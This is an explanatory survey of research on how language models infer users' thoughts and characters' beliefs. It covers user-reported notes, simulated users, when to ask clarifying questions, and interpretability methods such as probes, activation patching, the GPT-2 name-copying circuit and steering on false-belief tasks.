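In the next-message test by Jin and colleagues, the notes raised the average score from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. One user had asked what to do in Paris and received a five-day itinerary of about 1,500 words. Without the notes, the models variously predicted that the user would give travel dates, ask about the best season or want an itinerary for a shorter trip. The user had written in the note that there was too much information. Given that note, all three models predicted that the user would ask for just a few suggestions, and the user did ask for the top three.

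The notes can also be misleading. One user who was learning the piano complained in a private note about too many bullet points. Gemini therefore predicted that the user would ask for ordinary paragraphs, but the user never mentioned the formatting.

The improvement would probably be smaller with typical notes, because this test used only notes that a model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for quality. Participants could also add notes at any time, so some may have written a reaction after sending their next message, with that message in mind. Even with the notes, the average score was only slightly above 25, which means minimal overlap on this scale, so knowing what users report thinking is evidently far from enough to predict what they will say.

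Jin and colleagues also used the notes for training. They had a model rewrite replies that users had disliked, addressing the complaints, and then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, to prefer the rewritten versions. Its win rate, adjusted for writing style, rose from 22.5% to 48.1% on Arena-Hard, a test of following instructions.

Most of that gain didn't depend on the notes. When Jin and colleagues based the rewrites on users' follow-up messages instead, the win rate reached 43.6%, so the notes added only 4.5 of the 25.6 percentage points. Some of that may be due to having more examples, since the researchers found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction using the notes and only 450 using the messages. Arena-Hard doesn't measure whether the model got better at understanding individual users.

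### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

The difference between those two counts is a problem for companies that want to know whether users are satisfied, because they normally see only the messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In later turns, more than half contained feedback on an earlier reply, such as a request to label the axis of a graph. But the paper found that this feedback was a noisy signal for training.

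Follow-up requests are hard to interpret because satisfied users make them too. In ThoughtTrace, 57% of users' messages built on the previous task. Jin and colleagues found that this was the most common next step whether or not the user had liked the reply.

A user's silence can be just as ambiguous. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared users' ratings of coding agents built on different models. People sent 32% fewer messages when the agent used GPT-5, but they were less satisfied than with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper attributes the shorter conversations to users who stopped engaging, though fewer messages could also mean that an agent needed less help.

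The tone of a message provides some information. An unrelated paper, also called *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), found that programmers whose messages were more positive were more likely to click thumbs up than thumbs down. But only 32 messages had both measures, and people who click these buttons may be unusually open about their opinions.

### Simulated users

Testing an assistant with real people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. The model has to predict what someone with a particular goal would say throughout a conversation.

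In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these simulated users are. They used τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. They replaced its simulated customers with 451 people and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

The index averages six measures on a scale from 0 to 100. Four cover users' behaviour: their style, how much information they give at once, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. The other two are how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Without the style measure, which includes politeness and punctuation, the gap shrinks from 16.7 points to 11.5.

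The other differences matter more for inferring thoughts. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they changed approach without objecting. Agents succeeded more often and received higher ratings with them than with people. An assistant could do well with such users without being able to work out what a real person had left unsaid.

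The human participants were also playing a role. Zhou and colleagues told them what the customer wanted, and no real flights were at stake. Real customers may therefore differ even more from the simulated ones.

A more capable model doesn't reliably help. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites other research that also found simulated users too predictable and cooperative.

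A simulator can also resemble the average user but leave out the confused or annoyed ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) checks for this by grouping similar behaviours and comparing how common each group is among real and simulated users. Jin and colleagues suggest training simulators on notes like theirs to predict a user's thoughts along with the next message.

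### When asking is better than guessing

An assistant that doesn't know what a user wants can ask. Research on people suggests that asking often works better than trying harder to imagine the answer. Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments for *Perspective Mistaking* and found no evidence that people understand someone better when told to take that person's perspective. Eyal says in Americans for BGU's *Don’t Assume How Someone is Feeling, Just Ask* that taking the other person's perspective lowered accuracy overall, if anything, and sometimes made people more confident. People who could first talk to the other person about their opinions were much more accurate.

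People's guesses about someone also improve when they learn the right answers afterwards. Ickes told Bye that people who received this feedback improved by about 10% within a single session. A chatbot gets such feedback only if the user provides it.

But questions take effort to answer, and users can get tired of them. One user in ThoughtTrace wanted help with anxiety, and the assistant ended each reply with another question. The user eventually wrote, "Why do you always ask me questions instead of giving me solutions?"

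*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method called REVOIR for deciding when a question is worthwhile. The assistant estimates the probability of each thing the user might mean. It then simulates the results of acting immediately and of asking first, and asks if:

expected value after asking − cost of asking > expected value of acting now

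Suppose a user asks an assistant to book "the usual place", and there is a 70% chance that they mean the Italian restaurant and a 30% chance they mean the Thai one. The right booking has a value of 1, the wrong one has a value of 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Booking the Italian restaurant immediately has an expected value of 0.7, while asking first has an expected value of 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

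The answer changes if the user can fix a wrong booking and the corrected booking is worth 0.8 instead of 1. Acting immediately is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the assistant should book without asking. In tests where users could correct mistakes, REVOIR often found that asking first had no advantage.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead trains assistants to ask useful questions without demanding more effort than users are willing to give. Both the training and the tests hide details missing from a request from the assistant, so researchers can measure how much of that information its questions recover. The hidden details are a clearer answer key than users' notes, but they cover only what someone wanted from a request, not how they felt about the reply.

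Acting first and waiting for a correction works only if the user objects. People usually notice and report a booking at the wrong restaurant, but the user with the workout plan never told the assistant that its extra advice was unwelcome, and even asked for a diet next. An assistant that relied on corrections would have no reason to shorten its next answer.

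## How is a skill traced to a circuit, and what can GPT-2 show?

Researchers can look for more direct evidence than a model's replies by tracing an answer to a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out a specific task. One of the most detailed examples is in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. This circuit picks the right name to complete a sentence. The task doesn't involve beliefs, but finding the circuit showed how much work it takes to locate even a simple skill.

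### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) used probes to test whether activations reveal that a character is mistaken. Its 76 stories come in pairs. In one story, Ned photographs an apple on a tree and leaves before the wind blows it to the ground. In the matching story, he sees it fall. Both end with the same question about where Ned believes the apple is.

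Jamali and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the words of the question. They trained the probe on three-quarters of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 different splits. Guessing would identify the kind of story 50% of the time. The probe was right 75% of the time in models with at least 12 billion parameters (weights), and 67% of the time in models with up to 7 billion, which included three sizes of GPT-2.

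Yet these smaller models did no better than chance on questions about what a mistaken character believed. Their activations contained information that had little or no effect on their answers.

The probe also had an easier task than the models, since it only had to classify the type of story, not work out where Ned thinks the apple is. It might have relied on a phrase such as "is unaware that". When Jamali and colleagues shuffled the words within each story, accuracy fell to 55%, so single words can't explain most of the result. But shuffling also breaks up phrases, so they could still explain it.

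### Removing a part

Researchers can test whether a model uses a part by removing it and seeing what the model can no longer do, which is called ablation. The simplest way is to set the part's activation to zero, but later layers may rely on a typical value that isn't zero. The model can then fail because the value is unusual, not because it lacks information. Many researchers prefer mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many texts. If a head copies names, its average output still indicates that there is a name, but no longer which one.

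If a model fails after an ablation removes part of it, it needed that part for something, but perhaps not for the skill in question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model has to process English, recognise the landmark and recall its location, and an ablation can damage any of these abilities.

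### Patching, with numbers

Activation patching is more selective, because it tests only what differs between two texts. Suppose a model reads the story in which Sally is away when Anne moves the marble, and its logit for "basket" is 3 higher than its logit for "box". In an altered story, Sally stays and watches, and the logit for "basket" is 1 lower. The researchers then run the altered story again, but replace one activation with the value they saved from the first run. The difference rises to +2. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express such a result as a share of the whole effect:

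share restored = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

The same patch looks more effective when measured by probability. If "basket" and "box" were the only possible words, the probability of "basket" would be 95% in the clean run, 27% in the altered run and 88% after patching, so the patch would restore 90% of the effect.

Patching a part can restore 75% of the effect even if that part only passes on what earlier parts worked out. For example, patching the whole residual stream at the final position, after the last layer, always restores 100%, because the answer is already there. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much of the computation happens in the patched part.

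The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a clean activation into the altered run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show why the two tests can give different results. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a component there responds only to the two words together. If the altered text has random words instead, restoring the head's output doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. But putting the head's altered output into the clean run removes the answer. When two heads do the same job, restoring either one is enough to bring back the answer, and altering only one has no effect.

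### Testing a proposed algorithm

Interchange interventions use the same kind of swap to test a specific hypothesis about how the model gets its answer. Researchers write down an algorithm and guess which activations correspond to each step. For Sally, the algorithm might first determine whether she saw the marble move, then name its current location if she did and its original location if she didn't.

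They then take an activation from another story, in which a man watches someone move his keys from a drawer to a bag, and put it into the story in which Sally is away. If that activation represents "saw the move", the model should now answer "box". If the model answers "bag", the activation represents the keys' new location, not whether anyone saw the move.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps for which the model and the algorithm give the same answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this is a stricter test than getting the answers right, using a tiny network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs. There are 16 ways to pair the inputs and two steps to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm give the same answer for 26 of them (81.25%), so the network doesn't quite work the way the algorithm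 does.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) argues that a perfect score is unlikely for any network that has learned a complex task. But a middling score can mean little, because if half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer, swapping an activation with no influence would score 50% in a model that answers correctly. Scores should therefore be compared with those from swapping unrelated activations.

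### Four grades of evidence

These methods support different claims about a part of a model.

| Claim | Experiment that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable there | A probe predicts it on new stories | The model may not use it |
| The part is necessary | The answer breaks when researchers ablate the part or patch in an altered activation | The model may need the part for everything it reads |
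| The part is sufficient to change the answer | The answer changes to match an activation from another story | The part may only pass on an earlier result |
| The part serves this skill and no other | The same experiments have no effect on matched tasks that don't involve minds | Some task that nobody tried may also use it |

A part can meet the second and third standards but fail the fourth. For example, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traced how Qwen2.5-14B handles false-belief stories to attention heads that also work on stories about outdated photographs.

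### A complete example in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the indirect object a higher probability than the subject (here, "John") in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

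A simple algorithm can do this task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains. Three main groups of attention heads carry out the algorithm, in the order the table lists them. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Heads | Position where they act | Word they mostly attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | Record that the name is a repeat, and where it came before |
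| S-inhibition heads | the final "to" | the second "John" | Turn the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | the final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary", which raises its logit |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They wrote altered versions of the sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They then used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to one destination and leaves its other connections unchanged.

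Wang and colleagues first measured each head's direct effect on the output. Of the model's 144 heads, three had a large positive effect. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

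Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Using path patching into these heads, they identified four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four, the name-mover heads attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. The position signal has the larger effect.

Tracing the circuit back one more step led to two duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Another pair of heads gets the same information indirectly, through the word after the first "John".

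### How complete is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues' full circuit has 26 heads. When they mean-ablated all the other heads, the model kept 87% of its usual logit difference. A smaller circuit without some of the 26 heads came even closer to the usual logit difference, so a good match can't show that researchers have found every part that matters.

Ablation alone can make important heads look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, along with two heads that make the right answer less likely, perhaps to make the model less confident when it is wrong.

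Even with these additions, the circuit failed the hardest test of whether it was complete. If it were, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage. But a search for exceptions found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues also left the model's feed-forward parts in place when testing the circuit. When they removed all of these parts after the first layer, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task, but they didn't work out what those parts contribute.

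The circuit helped predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition, mentioning Mary twice should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, and GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the error.

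The circuit tracks which name occurs twice and does not depend on what John or Mary knows, wants or believes. GPT-2 small can get the answer right without representing either person's mind, even though a reader might explain that answer by saying that John wanted Mary to have a drink.

### When the method changes the result

Because researchers already knew this circuit well, Zhang and Nanda could use it to test activation patching. They altered the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. Using probability as the measure, they detected one of the three name-mover heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads with the replacement, but none of the name-mover heads and only two of the S-inhibition heads with noise. They recommend replacing words where possible, because noise gives the model input unlike anything in its training.

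The choice of which word to alter mattered even more. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three name-mover heads. The two experiments trace different information because altering the second "John" changes which name is repeated, while altering the first two names changes which names are available to copy.

The choice of measure can also completely hide a part of the model. In the altered sentences, GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of only about 3%, so a head that works against that answer could lower its probability by at most about 3 percentage points. Measuring probability revealed only one of the two such heads, while measuring the logit difference, which can fall below zero, revealed both.

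In stories about beliefs, too, the parts of the model that researchers find depend on what they change in the story. If they swap "basket" and "box", they will mainly find parts that handle places. If they change whether Sally watches, they will find parts that respond to what she saw, or to any other consequence of her being in the room. A report that some heads are "responsible for beliefs" is hard to interpret without knowing which change the researchers made.

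### Does GPT-2 have a belief skill to find?

GPT-2 XL, the largest version at 1.5 billion parameters, solved none of Kosinski's 40 false-belief tasks, and neither did any other model with up to 6.7 billion parameters. A model with a weak skill could still fail every task, because Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all 16 answers were right. But Jamali and colleagues scored each question separately, and models of this size still did no better than chance on false beliefs.

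Yadav, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Next Token Prediction in Theory of Mind (ToM) Tasks*, tested GPT-2 and Llama-2 on variations of ten stories from ExploreToM. They counted whichever word the model gave the highest probability as "correct", so their accuracy figures measure how confident the models were rather than how often they were right. They reported that these figures fell only slightly as they made the stories longer.

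### Size and the onset of the skill

Trott's study of 41 open-weight models shows more clearly when the skill appears, although it did not include GPT-2. It uses 192 passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there. The versions also vary whether the last sentence says what the character thinks or where he looks, which place the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last. Every passage mentions each place twice, so a circuit that discards repeated words, like the one in GPT-2 small, would not help.

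For each passage, Trott compared the probabilities of the two places. A model counted as sensitive to the character's knowledge if the new place became significantly more likely when the character had seen the move. Of the 41 models, 14 met this criterion. It is a weak test, because a model could pass by favouring the garage strongly when David is out and slightly less strongly when he is there, and so be right only half of the time.

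The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. GPT-3 scored about the same on these passages in 2022. Both scores are below the 82.7% accuracy of human readers, 613 people who each read one passage. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions had a clear effect.

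Size only roughly predicts performance, though. OLMo 2 13B did better than the 32B version. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

These results suggest gradual improvement more than a sudden jump. Kosinski's scores seem to rise suddenly partly because his scoring rule is strict. If a model's accuracy on each question improved from 90% to 98%, the share of tasks it solved would rise from 19% to 72%, assuming independent errors. That is close to the difference he found between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

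### Why nobody has found a belief circuit in GPT-2

No published study appears to claim a belief circuit in GPT-2, and the simplest explanation is that GPT-2 probably lacks the skill. Patching needs two stories to which the model responds differently. Suppose GPT-2's logit difference between "basket" and "box" is 0.5 when Sally is away and 0.4 when she watches. The whole effect is then only 0.1, so a patch that shifts the logit difference by a trivial 0.05 would appear to restore half of it. Researchers could still train a probe on GPT-2's activations, as Jamali and colleagues did, but they would have no correct behaviour to explain.

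Researchers who want to trace how a model tracks beliefs therefore need one that can do so and whose weights they can download. Its circuits may be more complex than the one in GPT-2 small. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that a few heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces how a far larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, retrieves what a character believes.

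## Can the mental states a model attributes to people be read from its activations?

Researchers can, to some extent, read the mental states a model attributes to people from its activations. In the better models with seven billion parameters or more, a probe can identify almost perfectly whether a statement about a story is true, and about four times in five whether a character believes it. It is less clear whether the model uses the information the probe detects, or whether that information amounts to a belief.

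### Noor and the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story.

Zhu and colleagues trained some probes to predict whether a character believes a statement, and others to predict whether a reader who knows everything would believe it.

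| Story | Statement | True in reality? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

Each probe read one attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token of the statement. The best head gave 97.8% accuracy for reality and 78.3% for the character's belief, where guessing would give 50%. Most heads were no better than chance on the character's belief, and those that were better were in the middle layers. DeepSeek-7B, the other model in the study, also represented reality more clearly than the character's belief.

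A third set of probes had to give both answers at once, that is, to pick the right row of the table. The best of these was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Oddly, the harder question got the higher score. One explanation is that the heads record two separate facts, whether the statement matches reality and whether the character saw the change. The four rows of the table are the combinations of these facts, so a four-way probe can pick the right row even if the model has never combined them into a belief. A yes-or-no probe only adds up evidence for and against, and seeing the swap can't count consistently for either answer, because it makes "almond milk" more likely to be Noor's view and "oat milk" less likely. With only those two facts, the yes-or-no probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%.

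The ten best heads for the character's belief scored between 76.5% and 78.3%. Zhu and colleagues found that all ten scored significantly above 75%, but they had picked them from about a thousand heads. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that Mistral's activations already encode Noor's belief, and not just the facts needed to infer it.

### Does steering change the answers?

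To test whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues steered them by adding a chosen direction to the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about what the character believes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Both" is the percentage of scenarios in which the model got both the true-belief and the false-belief version right.

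| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

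The last direction doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs. DeepSeek's score on false beliefs also rose, but its score on true beliefs fell and its "both" score hardly changed. DeepSeek had mainly become more likely to answer that characters were mistaken, whether or not they were.

The direction taken from the probes for the character's belief had almost no effect on either model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may mask its effect. Another possibility is that the models don't use this direction.

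Some of the answers that steering corrected already stated the right belief and only had the wrong option letter. This was true of three of the first eight examples that Zhu and colleagues list. In one, Mistral chose option b but wrote that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe, which was option a.

The steering did help on other tasks. With the directions from the belief questions, Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do rose from 30% to 40%. On the Sally-Anne-style stories in ToMi, its score on false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 57.5% to 57.7%, and its scores on three language tests changed by at most 1.1 points. The steering evidently doesn't disrupt the model in general, but MMLU and the language tests are too unlike false-belief stories to show that the heads are used only for reasoning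 about mental states.

### Bigger models and altered prompts

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of story to probe twelve Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The probes read the residual stream at each layer instead of single heads.

Accuracy for the character's belief generally rose with model size, but training mattered too. Accuracy reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is nearly as large but was trained on about a seventh as much text. Further training as a chat model raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version.

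Probes for what was really true in the story reached 95% accuracy on even the smallest Pythia model. Such a small model seems unlikely to have followed the stories, so the probe may have relied on a simpler cue. Reality in these stories is always the situation after the change, so a probe could do well by detecting that the statement repeats words from that event. Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance. This shows that the probes weren't simply memorising the examples, but it doesn't rule out a cue that correlates with the right answer.

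The probes for the character's belief were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Their accuracy generally fell when Bortoletto and colleagues put ten random tokens before the statement or added a second statement from an unrelated story. It also fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have helped. It rose when the story stated what the character believed at the start. The probes for reality stayed accurate throughout, at around 95% even with the unrelated statement.

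This difference may be weaker evidence about how models represent minds than it seems. A probe can get reality right from one fact, but reading the character's belief depends on a combination of two, so a change in the prompt can disrupt it in more ways.

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, using a simpler method, and got larger effects. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong completions of the same stories, then added that average to the residual stream. The share of scenarios in which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right rose from 47% to 91%. On a harder task, inferring beliefs from actions, the share rose from 31% to 87%.

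However, a direction made by subtracting wrong answers from right ones might favour right answers in general. Steering with it also raised scores on control stories in which nothing relevant changes. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that the steering does no harm, but it suggests that the direction isn't specific to beliefs.

### Single units and single neurons

Jamali and colleagues, who used probes to distinguish stories about true beliefs from stories about false ones, also looked for individual units (single numbers in the residual stream) whose values differ between the two. This followed up their earlier study of social reasoning in people, which used the single-neuron recordings that surgeons often make when preparing for brain surgery (Harvard Gazette, *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time*, 2021). In that study, 49 of 212 neurons (23%)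 in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex fired differently depending on whether another person's belief was true or false.

The share of such units was much smaller in language models. In each model's best layer, it averaged 3.9% for models with at least 12 billion parameters and 0.6% for those with up to 7 billion. The highest figure was 6.3%, in Falcon-40B.

Jamali and colleagues counted a unit if its difference was significant at the 0.05 level, and they describe no correction for testing thousands of units. At that level, about 5% of units would normally pass by chance, which is more than the large models' average. But the stories came in closely matched pairs, and the test ignored the pairing, which can push the false positive rate below 5%. The very low percentage in small models suggests that this happened. Shuffling the words of the stories lowered the percentage in large models but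 not in small ones, which is better evidence of a real effect. Even so, the units, like the probes, could be responding to a telltale phrase.

The parallel with the brain is loose, because any system that processes two kinds of story differently will have some parts that differ between them. Jamali and colleagues also conclude that the selected units seem to predict how well the model does, because those units differed more on stories that the probe classified correctly. But the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how well the model itself does, and they didn't change any units to see whether the model's answers changed.

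### Four standards for a belief

A probe can find information that a model never uses, as seems to have happened in the smaller models that Jamali and colleagues tested. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet, at least to some degree, to count as a belief. The standards are for a model's own beliefs, such as that Paris is in France, so the table adapts them to beliefs that a model attributes to someone else.

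| Standard | What it requires in Noor's case | Evidence from the three studies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reading matches what Noor believes | Partly met, at up to about 80% |
| Coherence | A reading that she believes it is oat milk goes with one that she doesn't believe it is almond milk, however the statement is worded | Mostly untested, and the sensitivity to prompts counts against it |
| Uniformity | The same reading works for milk, mangoes and marbles | Partly met, since some directions carry over to other tasks and stories |
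| Use | The model relies on the reading when it answers | Partly met by the two steering studies, and untested by Jamali and colleagues |

Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of why a probe's accuracy isn't enough. An earlier team had trained probes to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true, and these were over 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up on something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

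A similar test would be easy to run on Noor's beliefs. Each story already comes with two statements that can't both be true, so a coherent probe should accept exactly one of them. Zhu and colleagues scored each statement separately, so their accuracy figures don't show how often the probe does this.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to models' own beliefs. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Nobody seems to have tested the beliefs models attribute to people this thoroughly.

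Even an accurate reading of information that the model uses might not be specific to belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small part of the activations that holds the colour. When they replaced it with the corresponding part from another text, the model's answer about Anna changed to that text's colour. But the same part controlled the model's answers about reality almost as strongly. A different part of the activations, at the question, determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or with the facts.

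A probe on the first part could therefore read Anna's belief correctly, and steering that part would change the answer, even though it stores only a colour. Steele and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, using simple sentences with a few colours and, in one check, materials. They take no position on whether any of this counts as a belief.

### Training the early layers

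*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) used dialogues instead of stories. In one set, two people bargain over food, water and firewood. The researchers ran one copy of a model on a dialogue and transferred its activations at one layer to a second copy, which had to answer questions about what each person believed, wanted or intended. The second copy was right about the first negotiator's desires 41% of the time with activations from layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, and 2% of the time with activations from layer 24.

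Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers, whereas Zhu and Bortoletto found characters' beliefs in the middle ones. But activations in the first few layers are still close to the words themselves, so the second copy of the model could have recovered the dialogue from them and worked out the answer itself. It did about as well as the ordinary model, which scored 40%. Li and colleagues also found that ordinary probes worked well in early layers, but a probe might succeed just by detecting someone's repeated mentions of firewood.

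The steering in CoSToM is a form of training. Li and colleagues added small sets of adjustable weights to the early layers and trained them until the second copy of the model answered the questions about mental states correctly. The model then wrote the next turn in 100 negotiations, and human judges scored how well the replies took the other person's mental state into account. Llama-3's score rose from 0.165 to 0.485 out of 1 with CoSToM, and to 0.310 with more conventional training on the same data.

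The method looks useful for building better negotiators. It shows that training can put helpful information into the early layers, but not that the original model stored that information there.

### What a model registers about its user

All these experiments concern characters or people in a transcript. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to read attributes of the user, including age, education and socioeconomic status, from the activations of LLaMA-2-Chat. Others, including the nonprofit research lab Transluce, have continued this work.

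Traits such as age and education stay the same throughout a conversation, so clues about them build up from one message to the next, and researchers need only one label per user. A passing thought, such as annoyance at a long list of tips, may last for only one message, so researchers need the user to report it at the time.

No published study appears to have read a user's passing thoughts from a model's activations and checked them against what the user reported. CoSToM comes closest because it looks at what negotiators want and intend, which can change during a conversation. But the negotiators were talking to each other, not to the model.

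The notes that Jin and colleagues collected for ThoughtTrace would make such a study possible. Researchers could run an open-weight model on the recorded conversations and train a probe on its activations to predict, for example, whether the user was dissatisfied with the last reply. Since 72% of the reactions were plain approval, the probe would have to be right more often than that to be of interest. It should also do better than a classifier given only the text and better than the model's own answer when asked directly. If the probe beat the model's answer, the activations would contain information about the user's dissatisfaction that the answer didn't reflect.

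A probe still couldn't detect a thought that left no trace in the conversation, because the model computes its activations from the text alone. The user who privately objected to unrequested nutrition advice went on to ask for a diet based on it. A probe might show that the model represented this user as satisfied, but not that the user was annoyed.

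## How does LLaMA keep track of who believes what?

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a character's belief, but not how the model worked it out. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Nikhil Prakash, Natalie Shapira and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) traces the steps the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes. In very simple stories, the model numbers the people, containers and drinks in the order they appear. When asked what a person believes a container holds, it uses the numbers of the person and container to find the drink's number, then uses that number to find the word for the drink.

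### The restaurant story

Activation patching needs pairs of stories that differ in one detail and still make sense, and existing collections rarely provide them. In one story from BigToM, an older collection, opening a gate causes a flood. If researchers change the story so that the gate stays closed, the flood no longer makes sense. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote their own collection, CausalToM, in which they can change each name, container or drink separately.

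In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". When asked what she believes the bottle contains, it should answer "unknown", because nothing in the story suggests that she saw Bob fill it. Other versions add sentences about who can observe whom. If Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model should answer "beer" for the bottle.

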